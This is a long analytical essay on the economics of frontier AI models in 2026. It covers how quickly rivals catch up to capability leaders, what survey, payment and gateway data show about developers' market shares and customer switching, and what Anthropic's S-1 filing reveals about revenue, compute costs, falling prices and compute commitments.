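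One possible explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence of this and warns that its index may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the public ones understated the lag by almost half. On that basis, an apparent lag of four months could be seven or eight. The private results may overstate the lag, however, because some testers may have run the open-weight models through outside companies that served them badly.

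### How followers catch up

A follower can match an older model with much less compute than the pioneer used. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored within a point of GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about one seventh as much compute to train, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. At that rate, the compute needed would fall roughly 15-fold in a year.

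*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models by capability and tracks the least compute needed to reach each level over time. Even without some influential models, it finds that this requirement falls about 44-fold a year on average, and between 17-fold and 26-fold at three of the levels. These figures are much higher than the roughly threefold yearly efficiency gain that Cunningham and colleagues use. Followers may save more compute because, besides using better algorithms, they already know what works and can learn from the pioneer's model.

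How soon a developer with little compute can match the leader's model depends heavily on how fast the compute needed to do so falls. A follower with a tenth of the compute the leader used would need 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, ten months if it falls 15-fold, and about seven if it falls 44-fold. But the leader can use the more efficient methods too, so by then it will probably have a better model.

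Distillation can provide part of this saving. DeepSeek demonstrated it openly in January 2025, when it released Llama and Qwen models that it had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In 2026, developers alleged that competitors had distilled their models without permission. Even if true, the allegations don't show how much of the competitors' progress came from copying. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied outputs, which outsiders can't do. Distillation also can't begin until the follower can get answers from the leader's model, so the leader always has some time before others can copy it this way.

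Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Anthropic has since taken first place from OpenAI three times. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. In July 2026, that company released a model that scored about 150, a level OpenAI had reached nine months earlier. Meta assembled a new research team after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and its gap with the leader fell from 11.6 points in April 2025 to 6.0 a year later. All three companies also had a lot of money, so it's unclear from these cases how much was due to the people and how much to the compute they could buy.

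The spread of reasoning models shows how quickly AI developers can adopt a rival's idea. OpenAI released the first two in September 2024. By the end of February 2025, reasoning models were so common that Epoch, for simplicity, counts every model released after that as a reasoning model. OpenAI had kept the details of its method secret, so rivals must have worked out much of it themselves or learned it from new colleagues. DeepSeek helped by publishing R1's weights and an account of its training. Knowing that an approach works can also save a follower months of work on others that don't.

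Followers can also buy more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both rates continued, Anthropic's spending would rise by a third each year relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's faster growth in spending is consistent with its return to first place in June 2026, but more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. By Epoch's speculative estimates, xAI used seven to eight times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out four weeks later and scored 3 points higher.

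### A small leading group

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led in AI capability since GPT-4 was released. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI.

The table below shows the best model from each of seven other developers on the September list, which Anthropic's Fable 5 led. The last column shows how long before each model's release a record-setting model had first reached the same score.

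| Developer | Best model | Points behind Fable 5 | Months behind, at 14 points a year | Months behind the record at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
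| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly level, and the other six were within about two months of each other. Raman and colleagues found similar crowding on LM Arena, but here it is mostly behind the two leaders. Google may have been closer to the leaders than it looks, because its best model on the list came from Flash, its line of smaller models. In mid-November 2026, Epoch still ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places.

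Distillation, cheaper methods and published research mostly help a follower repeat what the leaders have already done. They can bring it within a few months of the leaders, but to pass them it needs advances of its own and usually a great deal of compute. Chinese developers have particular difficulty getting enough compute. Epoch estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own AI chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The steady Chinese lag is consistent with reliance on distillation, but a shortage of chips could also produce it.

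A developer that nearly catches the leader can fall behind again. Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind the leader in July 2024, but Llama 4 was more than 11 points behind when it came out nine months later.

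## Market shares of AI developers and how easily customers switch

No one publishes a full record of who buys which AI model. Estimates of market share come from surveys, payment records and companies that pass customers' requests on to AI developers, and they can differ on which developer led in the same period. Tully, Redfern and colleagues estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40% and OpenAI 27% of what companies spent in 2025 on models reached through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Seven weeks later, Wang, Kahl and Xu put OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026), with about 56% of large companies' spending on models.

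Tully and his co-authors work for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. Wang and her co-authors work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI. Both firms disclose these investments, but each found the company it partly owns in first place.

Two other sources record what customers do rather than what they report. Ramp manages expenses for more than 50,000 American businesses, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Each month, Ramp counts how many of them pay each AI developer by card or invoice. Vercel runs a gateway that lets software send requests to hundreds of models from different developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) describes the traffic of more than 200,000 teams.

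| Source | What it counts | Whom it covers | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Estimated spending on models through APIs | 495 decision-makers at American companies, plus startups' applications | Menlo invests in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues | Reported spending on models, and companies using each developer | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million; no AI coding startups | Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI |
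| Ramp | Firms that pay each developer, whatever the amount | American businesses that pay through Ramp | Ramp sells expense management |
| Vercel | Tokens, and spending at published prices | Teams that use its gateway | Vercel sells a service for using many models |

The difference in samples explains much of the disagreement between the two surveys, but probably not all of it. If both are right about the customers they cover, the customers Wang and colleagues left out would have to account for 52% of all spending to bring OpenAI's share down from 56% to 27%, even if they bought nothing from OpenAI. AI coding startups are unlikely to have spent that much. Tully and colleagues put spending on coding tools at $4 billion in 2025, compared with $12.5 billion on model APIs. If the makers of those tools had spent all $4 billion on models from OpenAI's competitors, OpenAI would still have had 38%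 of the total.

Other startups and smaller businesses could account for some of the remaining 11 points. Different ideas of what counts as spending on models could also contribute, as could chance, because Wang and colleagues had only 100 respondents and did not choose them at random.

Estimates of customer numbers are more consistent. Of the companies in Wang and colleagues' sample, 78% used OpenAI's models in their operations and 44% used Anthropic's. OpenAI was also well ahead in Ramp's payment data in January 2026. If Menlo's estimate is right, Anthropic had fewer customers than OpenAI at that point but earned more from each through its API.

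### Which developers businesses pay

Menlo has the longest series. Willison (2024) quotes its figures for late 2024, and Menlo Ventures (2025) gives those for the middle of 2025.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% |
| Late 2024 | 24% | 34% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |

OpenAI's apparent rise from 25% to 27% after the middle of 2025 could come entirely from a change in how Menlo defined market share. According to a footnote in Menlo Ventures (2025), the mid-2025 shares measure how much companies used each model. The later figures estimate spending, which gives more weight to developers with expensive models. Tully and colleagues also compare their spending estimate with the same 50% for 2023 that Menlo had earlier presented as a share of usage.

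OpenAI lost nearly half of its market share in about two years, though the decline is more certain than its exact size. Its capability leads faded much faster, since rivals took a median of 90 days to match a record-setting model.

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported that 35.8% of firms paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3% paid Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put it four percentage points ahead in August.

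| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying for any AI | Firms paying both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | about 56% | about 27% |

The last column can be calculated from the others. In April, the shares for Anthropic and OpenAI added up to 66.7%, but only 50.6% of firms paid for any AI. Therefore at least 16.1% of firms, or nearly half of Anthropic's customers, must have paid both companies.

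Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* asked whether Anthropic was gaining at OpenAI's expense. Over the next three months, Anthropic's share rose by 14.9 points while OpenAI's fell by only 3.6. The share of firms that paid for any AI rose by 3.8 points, so first-time buyers can't explain most of Anthropic's gain either. Many firms that already paid for AI apparently added Anthropic without dropping OpenAI.

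The levels before and after April may not be comparable. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) put OpenAI at 39.5% in June, down 0.1 percentage points from May. OpenAI must have gained more than seven points in May, after hardly growing in the previous year. A change in Ramp's data could explain this jump more easily than a sudden rush of buyers could. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less affected because both companies' figures jumped. It grew from 2.1 points in April to 2.9 in June and 4.0 in August.

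According to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026), Ramp's index doesn't measure how much a firm spends or uses. A company with one subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. Ramp probably also misses firms that buy Claude through a cloud company or get Gemini with Google's office software, because they don't pay an AI developer separately. Google's 4.5% in January is therefore probably too low.

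### Tokens and spending

In July 2026, Anthropic handled 30% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but received 65% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as other developers' tokens. Open-weight models had a larger share of tokens than of spending, as the table below shows. The table's August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

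| Month in 2026 | Open-weight models' share of tokens | Open-weight models' share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | 61% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 9% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |

Open-weight models had 71% of tokens and about 23% of spending in September, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Until June, they took over a lot of cheap work but earned little from it. That began to change with GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which accounted for all of July's increase in spending on open-weight models. Both cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and customers used them for long programming and office tasks that had mostly gone to closed models.

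Shares of tokens can change quickly. DeepSeek's share rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). By July it had reached about 25%, while Google's had fallen from 38% in April to 11%. But Anthropic took at least 61% of spending in every month from December 2025 to August 2026.

A developer's income can fall even when its share of spending barely changes. Suppose a company sends 100 million tokens a month to a model that costs $10 per million, then moves half of them to one that costs 50 cents per million. The expensive model still receives 95% of the company's spending, but its developer earns $500 a month instead of $1,000. On Vercel's gateway, growth more than made up for any such losses to Anthropic. Total spending rose by 74% between May and July, and Anthropic's share was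 65% in both months, so its sales there also rose by about 74%.

These shares apply to software teams that chose a service offering many models. Ramp found that only 6.4% of its AI-buying firms used such services in August. Tully and colleagues estimated that open-weight models had 11% of the business market in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Vercel's figures also overstate what customers with discounts pay, because Vercel values every request at the developer's published price.

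### Consumers

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so analysts usually compare visits to the chatbots' websites. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT at 57–68% of visits in March 2026, down from over 87% a year earlier, and Gemini at 18–25%. The article doesn't name the firm that measured the traffic, and the wide ranges suggest it combined several measurements. Even the top of ChatGPT's range is at least 19 points below the previous year's figure, so it is fairly safe to conclude that its share fell.

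ChatGPT can lose share while gaining users, because the market is growing. Counts of website visits leave out people who use phone apps or who use Gemini inside Google's search engine or office software. Google can offer its model to people who weren't looking for a chatbot. That access may explain much of Gemini's rise, but traffic figures can't separate its effect from that of improvements in the model.

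### Changing supplier and using several

Menlo's mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders found that 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had made no change. With so few respondents, the 11% could easily be off by five points in either direction, but it still suggests most companies kept the same supplier.

OpenAI's share of companies' model usage nevertheless fell from 34% to 25% between late 2024 and the middle of 2025. Menlo estimated that companies' spending on models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over those months. If shares of usage were also shares of spending, OpenAI's sales rose from $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, but it won only about 19% of the new spending. Its share could therefore have fallen without a single customer leaving, and a developer can lose its lead the same way in a market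 that grows this fast.

Market shares can also shift while few customers leave if customers use several suppliers at once, which is called multihoming. Of the companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 81% were using or testing models from three or more families. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 68%. A company that already pays two developers can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract, and that move might not have counted as changing supplier in Menlo's survey.

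Larger users spread their work across more models. In April 2026, teams that sent 1,000 to 10,000 requests a month through Vercel's gateway regularly used three models on average, while those that sent over 10 million used 35. A team might use a cheap model to sort incoming questions, an expensive one to answer the hard ones and another to read screenshots. If one developer raises its prices or has an outage, the team can redirect requests within hours by changing a setting.

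Companies can buy cheap models in addition to more expensive ones instead of as replacements. Among firms Ramp studied that use platforms with open-weight and Chinese models, 93.2% also paid Anthropic in June, 85.8% paid OpenAI and 96.4% paid at least one of the two, so 82.6% paid both. These firms are not typical. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying firm, which makes them the kind of customer a developer would most like to keep.

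Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which used data from OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rises quickly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mostly took work from existing models, while others mostly brought in new use, and applications commonly used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that models differ enough for developers to keep some power over prices despite rapid technical change. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud. It found that the leading models changed often but customers kept using less capable ones, and that no model was the favourite for every kind of work.

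Customers switch models much more readily than they switch developers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports Vercel's estimate that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch and then halves about every six weeks. Much of the lost use moves to a newer model from the same company. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month, although the older versions were still available.

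Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most expensive model, on 9 June 2026 but had to withdraw it on 12 June because of American export controls, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). When the model came back on 1 July, its daily traffic returned to almost exactly the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it that month were new to it. Vercel presents this as evidence that nothing ties customers to a model, but the evidence is weak because a model on sale for only a few days will have few old customers to win back.

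The second test came when Anthropic offered Claude Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token as Fable 5. In August, nine in ten teams that had been using Fable 5 reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Fable 5's share of gateway spending fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, but Anthropic's total hardly changed. A developer with a good cheaper model can keep customers who give up its best one, though it earns less per token from them.

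Anthropic may lose customers who want very cheap tokens, because they can get them from OpenAI but not from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic's cheapest model on the gateway cost about two thirds of the average price per token. OpenAI's cheapest cost a sixth of the average and accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added that month.

Wang and colleagues argue that switching costs are rising. They point to the many OpenAI customers who still use older models because these "work well enough". Only 46% of OpenAI's customers used its latest models, compared with 75% of Anthropic's. But a customer may keep an old model because it doesn't need a better one, even if it could easily switch suppliers. Evidence of rising switching costs would have to include customers who preferred another supplier but stayed. The executives in the survey did expect to stay mostly with their current suppliers, with OpenAI's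 share of their spending falling only from 56% to 53% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

Switching is probably easiest for a program that sends short, standard requests. It is harder for a company that has adjusted its instructions and tests to one model, or trained its staff on one developer's coding tool. Vercel's customers mostly send short, standard requests. In July, three in five of its larger teams changed at least a quarter of their model mix from the month before, although this includes moves between models from the same developer. Most of Menlo's respondents, a broader group, had changed supplier less than once a year.

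### Whether the most capable model wins

Business customers don't seem to have simply bought the most capable model. OpenAI led the ECI for 80% of the time between late February 2024 and early June 2026, but its share fell by nearly half in Menlo's series. Anthropic, which led for 15% of the time, became the largest supplier. Anthropic also passed OpenAI on Ramp's index in April 2026, two months before regaining first place on the ECI. Delays in buying can't easily explain this, because OpenAI had held first place for most of the previous year and a half.

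The claim holds up better for particular tasks. Tully and colleagues write that Anthropic led the main coding leaderboards for 18 months from June 2024. They estimate that it had 54% of the coding market in late 2025, up from 42% six months earlier, while OpenAI had 21%. Wang and colleagues, who have the opposite financial interest, also found Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. OpenAI led in general chatbots, customer support and searching a company's own documents. These were among the first jobs that companies gave to AI, so being early may have mattered as much there as having the better model.

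Coding uses a great many tokens, so a lead in coding can be worth more than a lead across dozens of benchmarks. But choosing the task after seeing who won makes it impossible to disprove the claim that the most capable model sells best, because "most capable" then means whatever customers preferred. A fair test requires choosing the task and the benchmark before looking at sales.

Companies consider security and price as well as performance when choosing a model. In Menlo's 2024 survey, those that had switched models most often cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and new capabilities (41%). Ramp has since heard from businesses that make a cheaper model the default for all staff because it does the work well enough.

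For most tokens, customers don't insist on the best model. Tunguz (2026), in *Model release exhaustion*, calculated that the average token on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026 came from a model that scored about 77% as high as the best one on Artificial Analysis's index. Customers paid a blended price of about 50 cents per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. As Tunguz notes, these figures leave out what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where expensive models probably have a larger share.

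Spending follows capability more closely than token use does, but the most capable model doesn't always receive the most spending. In late August, Fable 5 led the ECI, but Opus 5 received more than four times as much of the spending on Vercel's gateway. By October, Opus 5.5 was the gateway's top model by spending, with just over 14%, and more teams used Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models than used Opus.

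Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart in September 2026 at the same price, and Artificial Analysis soon gave them the same score. In their first 12 days, Astra took 7.7% of gateway spending and Fable 5.1 took 3.7%. Benchmarks and price can't account for this twofold difference. One likely reason is that Fable 5.1 had to compete with Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5, which many of the company's customers had just found good enough.

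## Revenue, prices and costs of a capability lead

A developer makes a profit only if its revenue exceeds what it spends on compute, sales and the research behind its next model. Outsiders mostly had to guess at these costs until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November with results for July to September.

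### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The table combines these results with compute costs calculated from figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

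| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. That ratio then fell at a pace that couldn't be expected to last, and it rose again in the third quarter of 2026.

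CNN Chile attributes the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute that Anthropic bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for its donation programme. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes items such as employees' share awards, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15%. This measure seems to exclude the donations too, so expensive compute probably explains most of the fall.

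Anthropic said in the prospectus that its customers consistently wanted more than its compute could supply. A developer in that position has to turn customers away or pay whatever compute costs at the time. Paying may make sense if a rival would otherwise win those customers, but part of what the lead earns then goes to the compute's owners.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. Nearly all of it came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss although it has paid nothing. Existing shareholders will still own a smaller part of the company when the notes convert. The Indian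 Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $72.4 billion for such charges in the first half of the year, and CNN Chile gives $94.3 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $22 billion for the third quarter. thezvi suggests treating the notes as if the lenders had already converted them.

According to press reports, OpenAI, which is privately held, had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent $20.9 billion, about a fifth more than Anthropic, and took in 41% less. The two companies' models scored nearly the same on benchmarks, so capability can't explain much of this difference. One likely cause is that OpenAI has over a billion users who pay nothing, whereas Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of the year.

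The $10 billion is hard to reconcile with a September report by Axios, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is only $40 billion a year. Growth explains some of the gap, because annual recurring revenue is extrapolated from only the most recent weeks. But if September brought in a twelfth of $70 billion, July and August would have averaged only $2.1 billion each, and September's revenue would have been almost three times that.

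Anthropic's figures are much more consistent. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the company defines its run rate as usage fees over the last 28 days times 13, plus monthly subscription fees times 12. At the end of September this came to about $71 billion, 5% more than four times the quarter's revenue. Axios's sources may have used a looser definition for OpenAI, such as one that includes contracts that haven't started yet, or one of the two reports about OpenAI may be wrong. The quarterly figure is the better guide to what OpenAI earned over those three months.

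### Revenue from recent models

In a statement quoted by OnlyCFO, Anthropic disclosed that over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released in the six months to 30 September. This could mean that a model loses most of its value within half a year.

Fast growth accounts for much of the 80%, however. In the first quarter of 2026, all of Anthropic's revenue came from models released before April. If customers had kept spending the same amount on those models, newer ones would still have brought in 72% of third-quarter revenue, because total revenue had more than tripled. Revenue from the older models actually fell by more than 25%, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to less than $3.4 billion in the third.

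Customers may have left the older models because rivals had something better, in which case a developer that stops releasing models will quickly lose its revenue. Or they may have moved to newer Claude models just because Anthropic offered them. Suppose a developer sells $100 million a month, $80 million of it from new models. Without the new models, it might have sold only $30 million if rivals were taking its customers, but $95 million if customers were merely upgrading. New models make up 80% of revenue in both cases, but they add $70 million a month in the first and $5 million in the second.

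Net revenue retention helps to tell these apart. It compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting customers who have left as spending nothing. Anthropic's figure was about 900% at the end of September, so customers who had spent $100 in the third quarter of 2025 spent about $900 a year later. The measure leaves out people on its Pro and Max subscriptions. If rivals had been taking many of Anthropic's customers, the ones who stayed would have had to increase their spending more than ninefold, so upgrading is the more natural explanation.

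A few huge customers could distort this average. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express, and for 21% in the third quarter, or $3.6 billion, according to OnlyCFO. Suppose that $1 billion of Anthropic's $1.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025 came from customers the measure covers, who then spent $9 billion a year later. Even if the five largest customers were all in this group and had spent almost nothing in 2025, the others would have increased their spending more than fivefold.

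The five companies are still a weak point for Anthropic, because customers that spend this much have good reason to test every rival model. If they moved half of their spending elsewhere, Anthropic would lose $1.8 billion of revenue a quarter but, at the margins it reported for the first half of the year, would save less than $300 million in serving costs.

Retention also can't show what customers would have done if Anthropic had stopped improving its models, since it never did. The third quarter is a rough test, because thezvi thinks that Anthropic's models were then weaker in practical use relative to their rivals, and that people disliked several versions of Opus. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, but its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 47%. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*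 reports that the run rate rose by $10 billion in October, to about $81 billion. This is a single episode, and thezvi mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including the summer season and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. But it suggests that a developer that falls slightly behind loses new business before it loses existing business.

Customers are also using more of Anthropic's products. In the third quarter, over half of those who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% in late 2025. Customers who use both would have more to rearrange if they left, which gives some support to PitchBook's view that switching costs outlast leads on benchmarks. However, they may use more of the products simply because they like them.

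### Falling prices

Customers who stay may still pay less. Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, according to TechCentral.ie. That is a fall of 97%, with the price halving roughly every four months.

The price of the best model doesn't have to fall at this rate. A developer that releases a better model at the old price gives customers more for their money and still earns as much per token. It loses its pricing power only when a rival offers an equally good model. After that, an older model is worth little more than the cheapest equivalent.

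In 2026, developers cut the prices of leading models too. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. Tom's Hardware reports that a task on Opus 5.5 cost customers about 40% less than on Opus 5, because the new model also used fewer tokens. Anthropic says it preserved its margins. But if a developer's price and cost per task both fall by 40%, its profit per task also falls by 40%, even though its percentage margin stays the same. It then needs to sell two thirds more tasks to earn the same profit.

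So far, Anthropic has found the extra work. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. After a cut that large, usage would have to grow tenfold to keep spending level. But Ramp found in 2026 that businesses' spending on AI had stalled while the volume they used kept rising. If volume rises by 50% and spending doesn't change, the average price has fallen by a third.

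Ramp's finding is compatible with Anthropic's 900% retention, because the two cover different customers and retention compares quarters a year apart. If a group of customers increased its spending eightfold by June and then by only an eighth by September, its retention in September would still be 900%. Anthropic warned investors that customers could spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

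### When a model pays for itself

Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced the 85 cents to 66. Most of the partner fees go to the cloud companies that resell Claude, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that payments to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year.

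Whether 66 cents is enough depends on how long each model keeps selling. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and brings in $600 million in its first month. If two thirds of that is left after serving and selling costs, the model contributes $400 million toward its development cost that month. The table shows the total contribution for two useful lives and three rates at which falling prices might reduce the monthly contribution.

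| Monthly fall in the contribution | Six-month life | Eighteen-month life | Time to recover $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 7.5 months |
| 10% | $1.9 billion | $3.4 billion | about 13 months |
| 15% | $1.7 billion | $2.5 billion | never |

With a six-month life, the model loses money in every case. With an eighteen-month life, it makes a large profit if its contribution holds steady and a small one if the contribution falls by 10% a month. At 15%, the rate of Morningstar's price decline, the model can't recover its cost however long it stays on sale, because the later months bring in so little. The last row is pessimistic because it allows for no extra use as the model gets cheaper. Use would have to grow by about 18% a month to cancel out the 15% fall.

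When customers upgrade to the same developer's next model, the old model stops earning but the customers keep paying, so the developer has to consider what the whole series of models earns. If it needs a new model costing $3 billion every six months to maintain a contribution of $400 million a month, it spends $6 billion a year to earn $4.8 billion. If one model every eighteen months is enough, it spends an average of $2 billion a year and keeps $2.8 billion.

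Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 would drop to about 55.5% if half of its research and development counted as a cost of sales. This implies that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on research and development in that period. It had $10.7 billion left after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing, which was just enough to cover the research, before other overheads. If the same research could support sales for eighteen months, Anthropic would need to spend only about $3.2 billion on research every half-year and would have over $7 billion left.

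This comparison makes the models on sale look somewhat less profitable than they are, because most of the research spending is for models that customers can't buy yet. Anthropic spent about five times as much on research in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so its current models probably cost much less to develop than their successors will. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on one model, then earns $3 billion from it in a year when it spends $5 billion on the next. It reports a $2 billion loss for that year, although the first model earned three times what it cost. The loss does no harm if the second model earns more than $5 billion. But if rivals match the second model after a few months, the developer may lose more on it than it made on the first.

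OnlyCFO points out that ordinary software companies could build a product once and profit from it for several years. Anthropic might make up for having less time to profit from each model if AI makes its research much cheaper, but rivals with similar tools could use their savings to release models even more often.

### Compute commitments

Anthropic has to plan for compute over a much longer period than any of its models stays in the lead. By early November 2026, it had signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

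Some of the contracts are conditional, and Anthropic can cancel others, so it may spend less. But according to figures in Hindustan Times, it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion whether or not it uses their machines.

Such contracts can protect a lead. Chips and power are scarce, and nobody else can use the capacity Anthropic has reserved. Long-term capacity is also cheaper, as Anthropic's third quarter showed. A newcomer with an excellent model but no reserved compute would have to serve customers at higher cost or turn many away.

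Anthropic's contracts for data centre capacity do little to hold back its richest rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own data centres, and Anthropic's payments help them build more. If Anthropic gave up some of its capacity, these companies could readily use it for their own models.

The danger is that a developer must keep paying for compute after its customers have left. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 billion a year and spends $60 billion on compute and $30 billion on other costs, for a profit of $10 billion. If it loses its lead and a fifth of its revenue while its costs stay the same, it loses $10 billion a year. If it could also cut its compute bill by a fifth, it would still make a profit of $2 billion.

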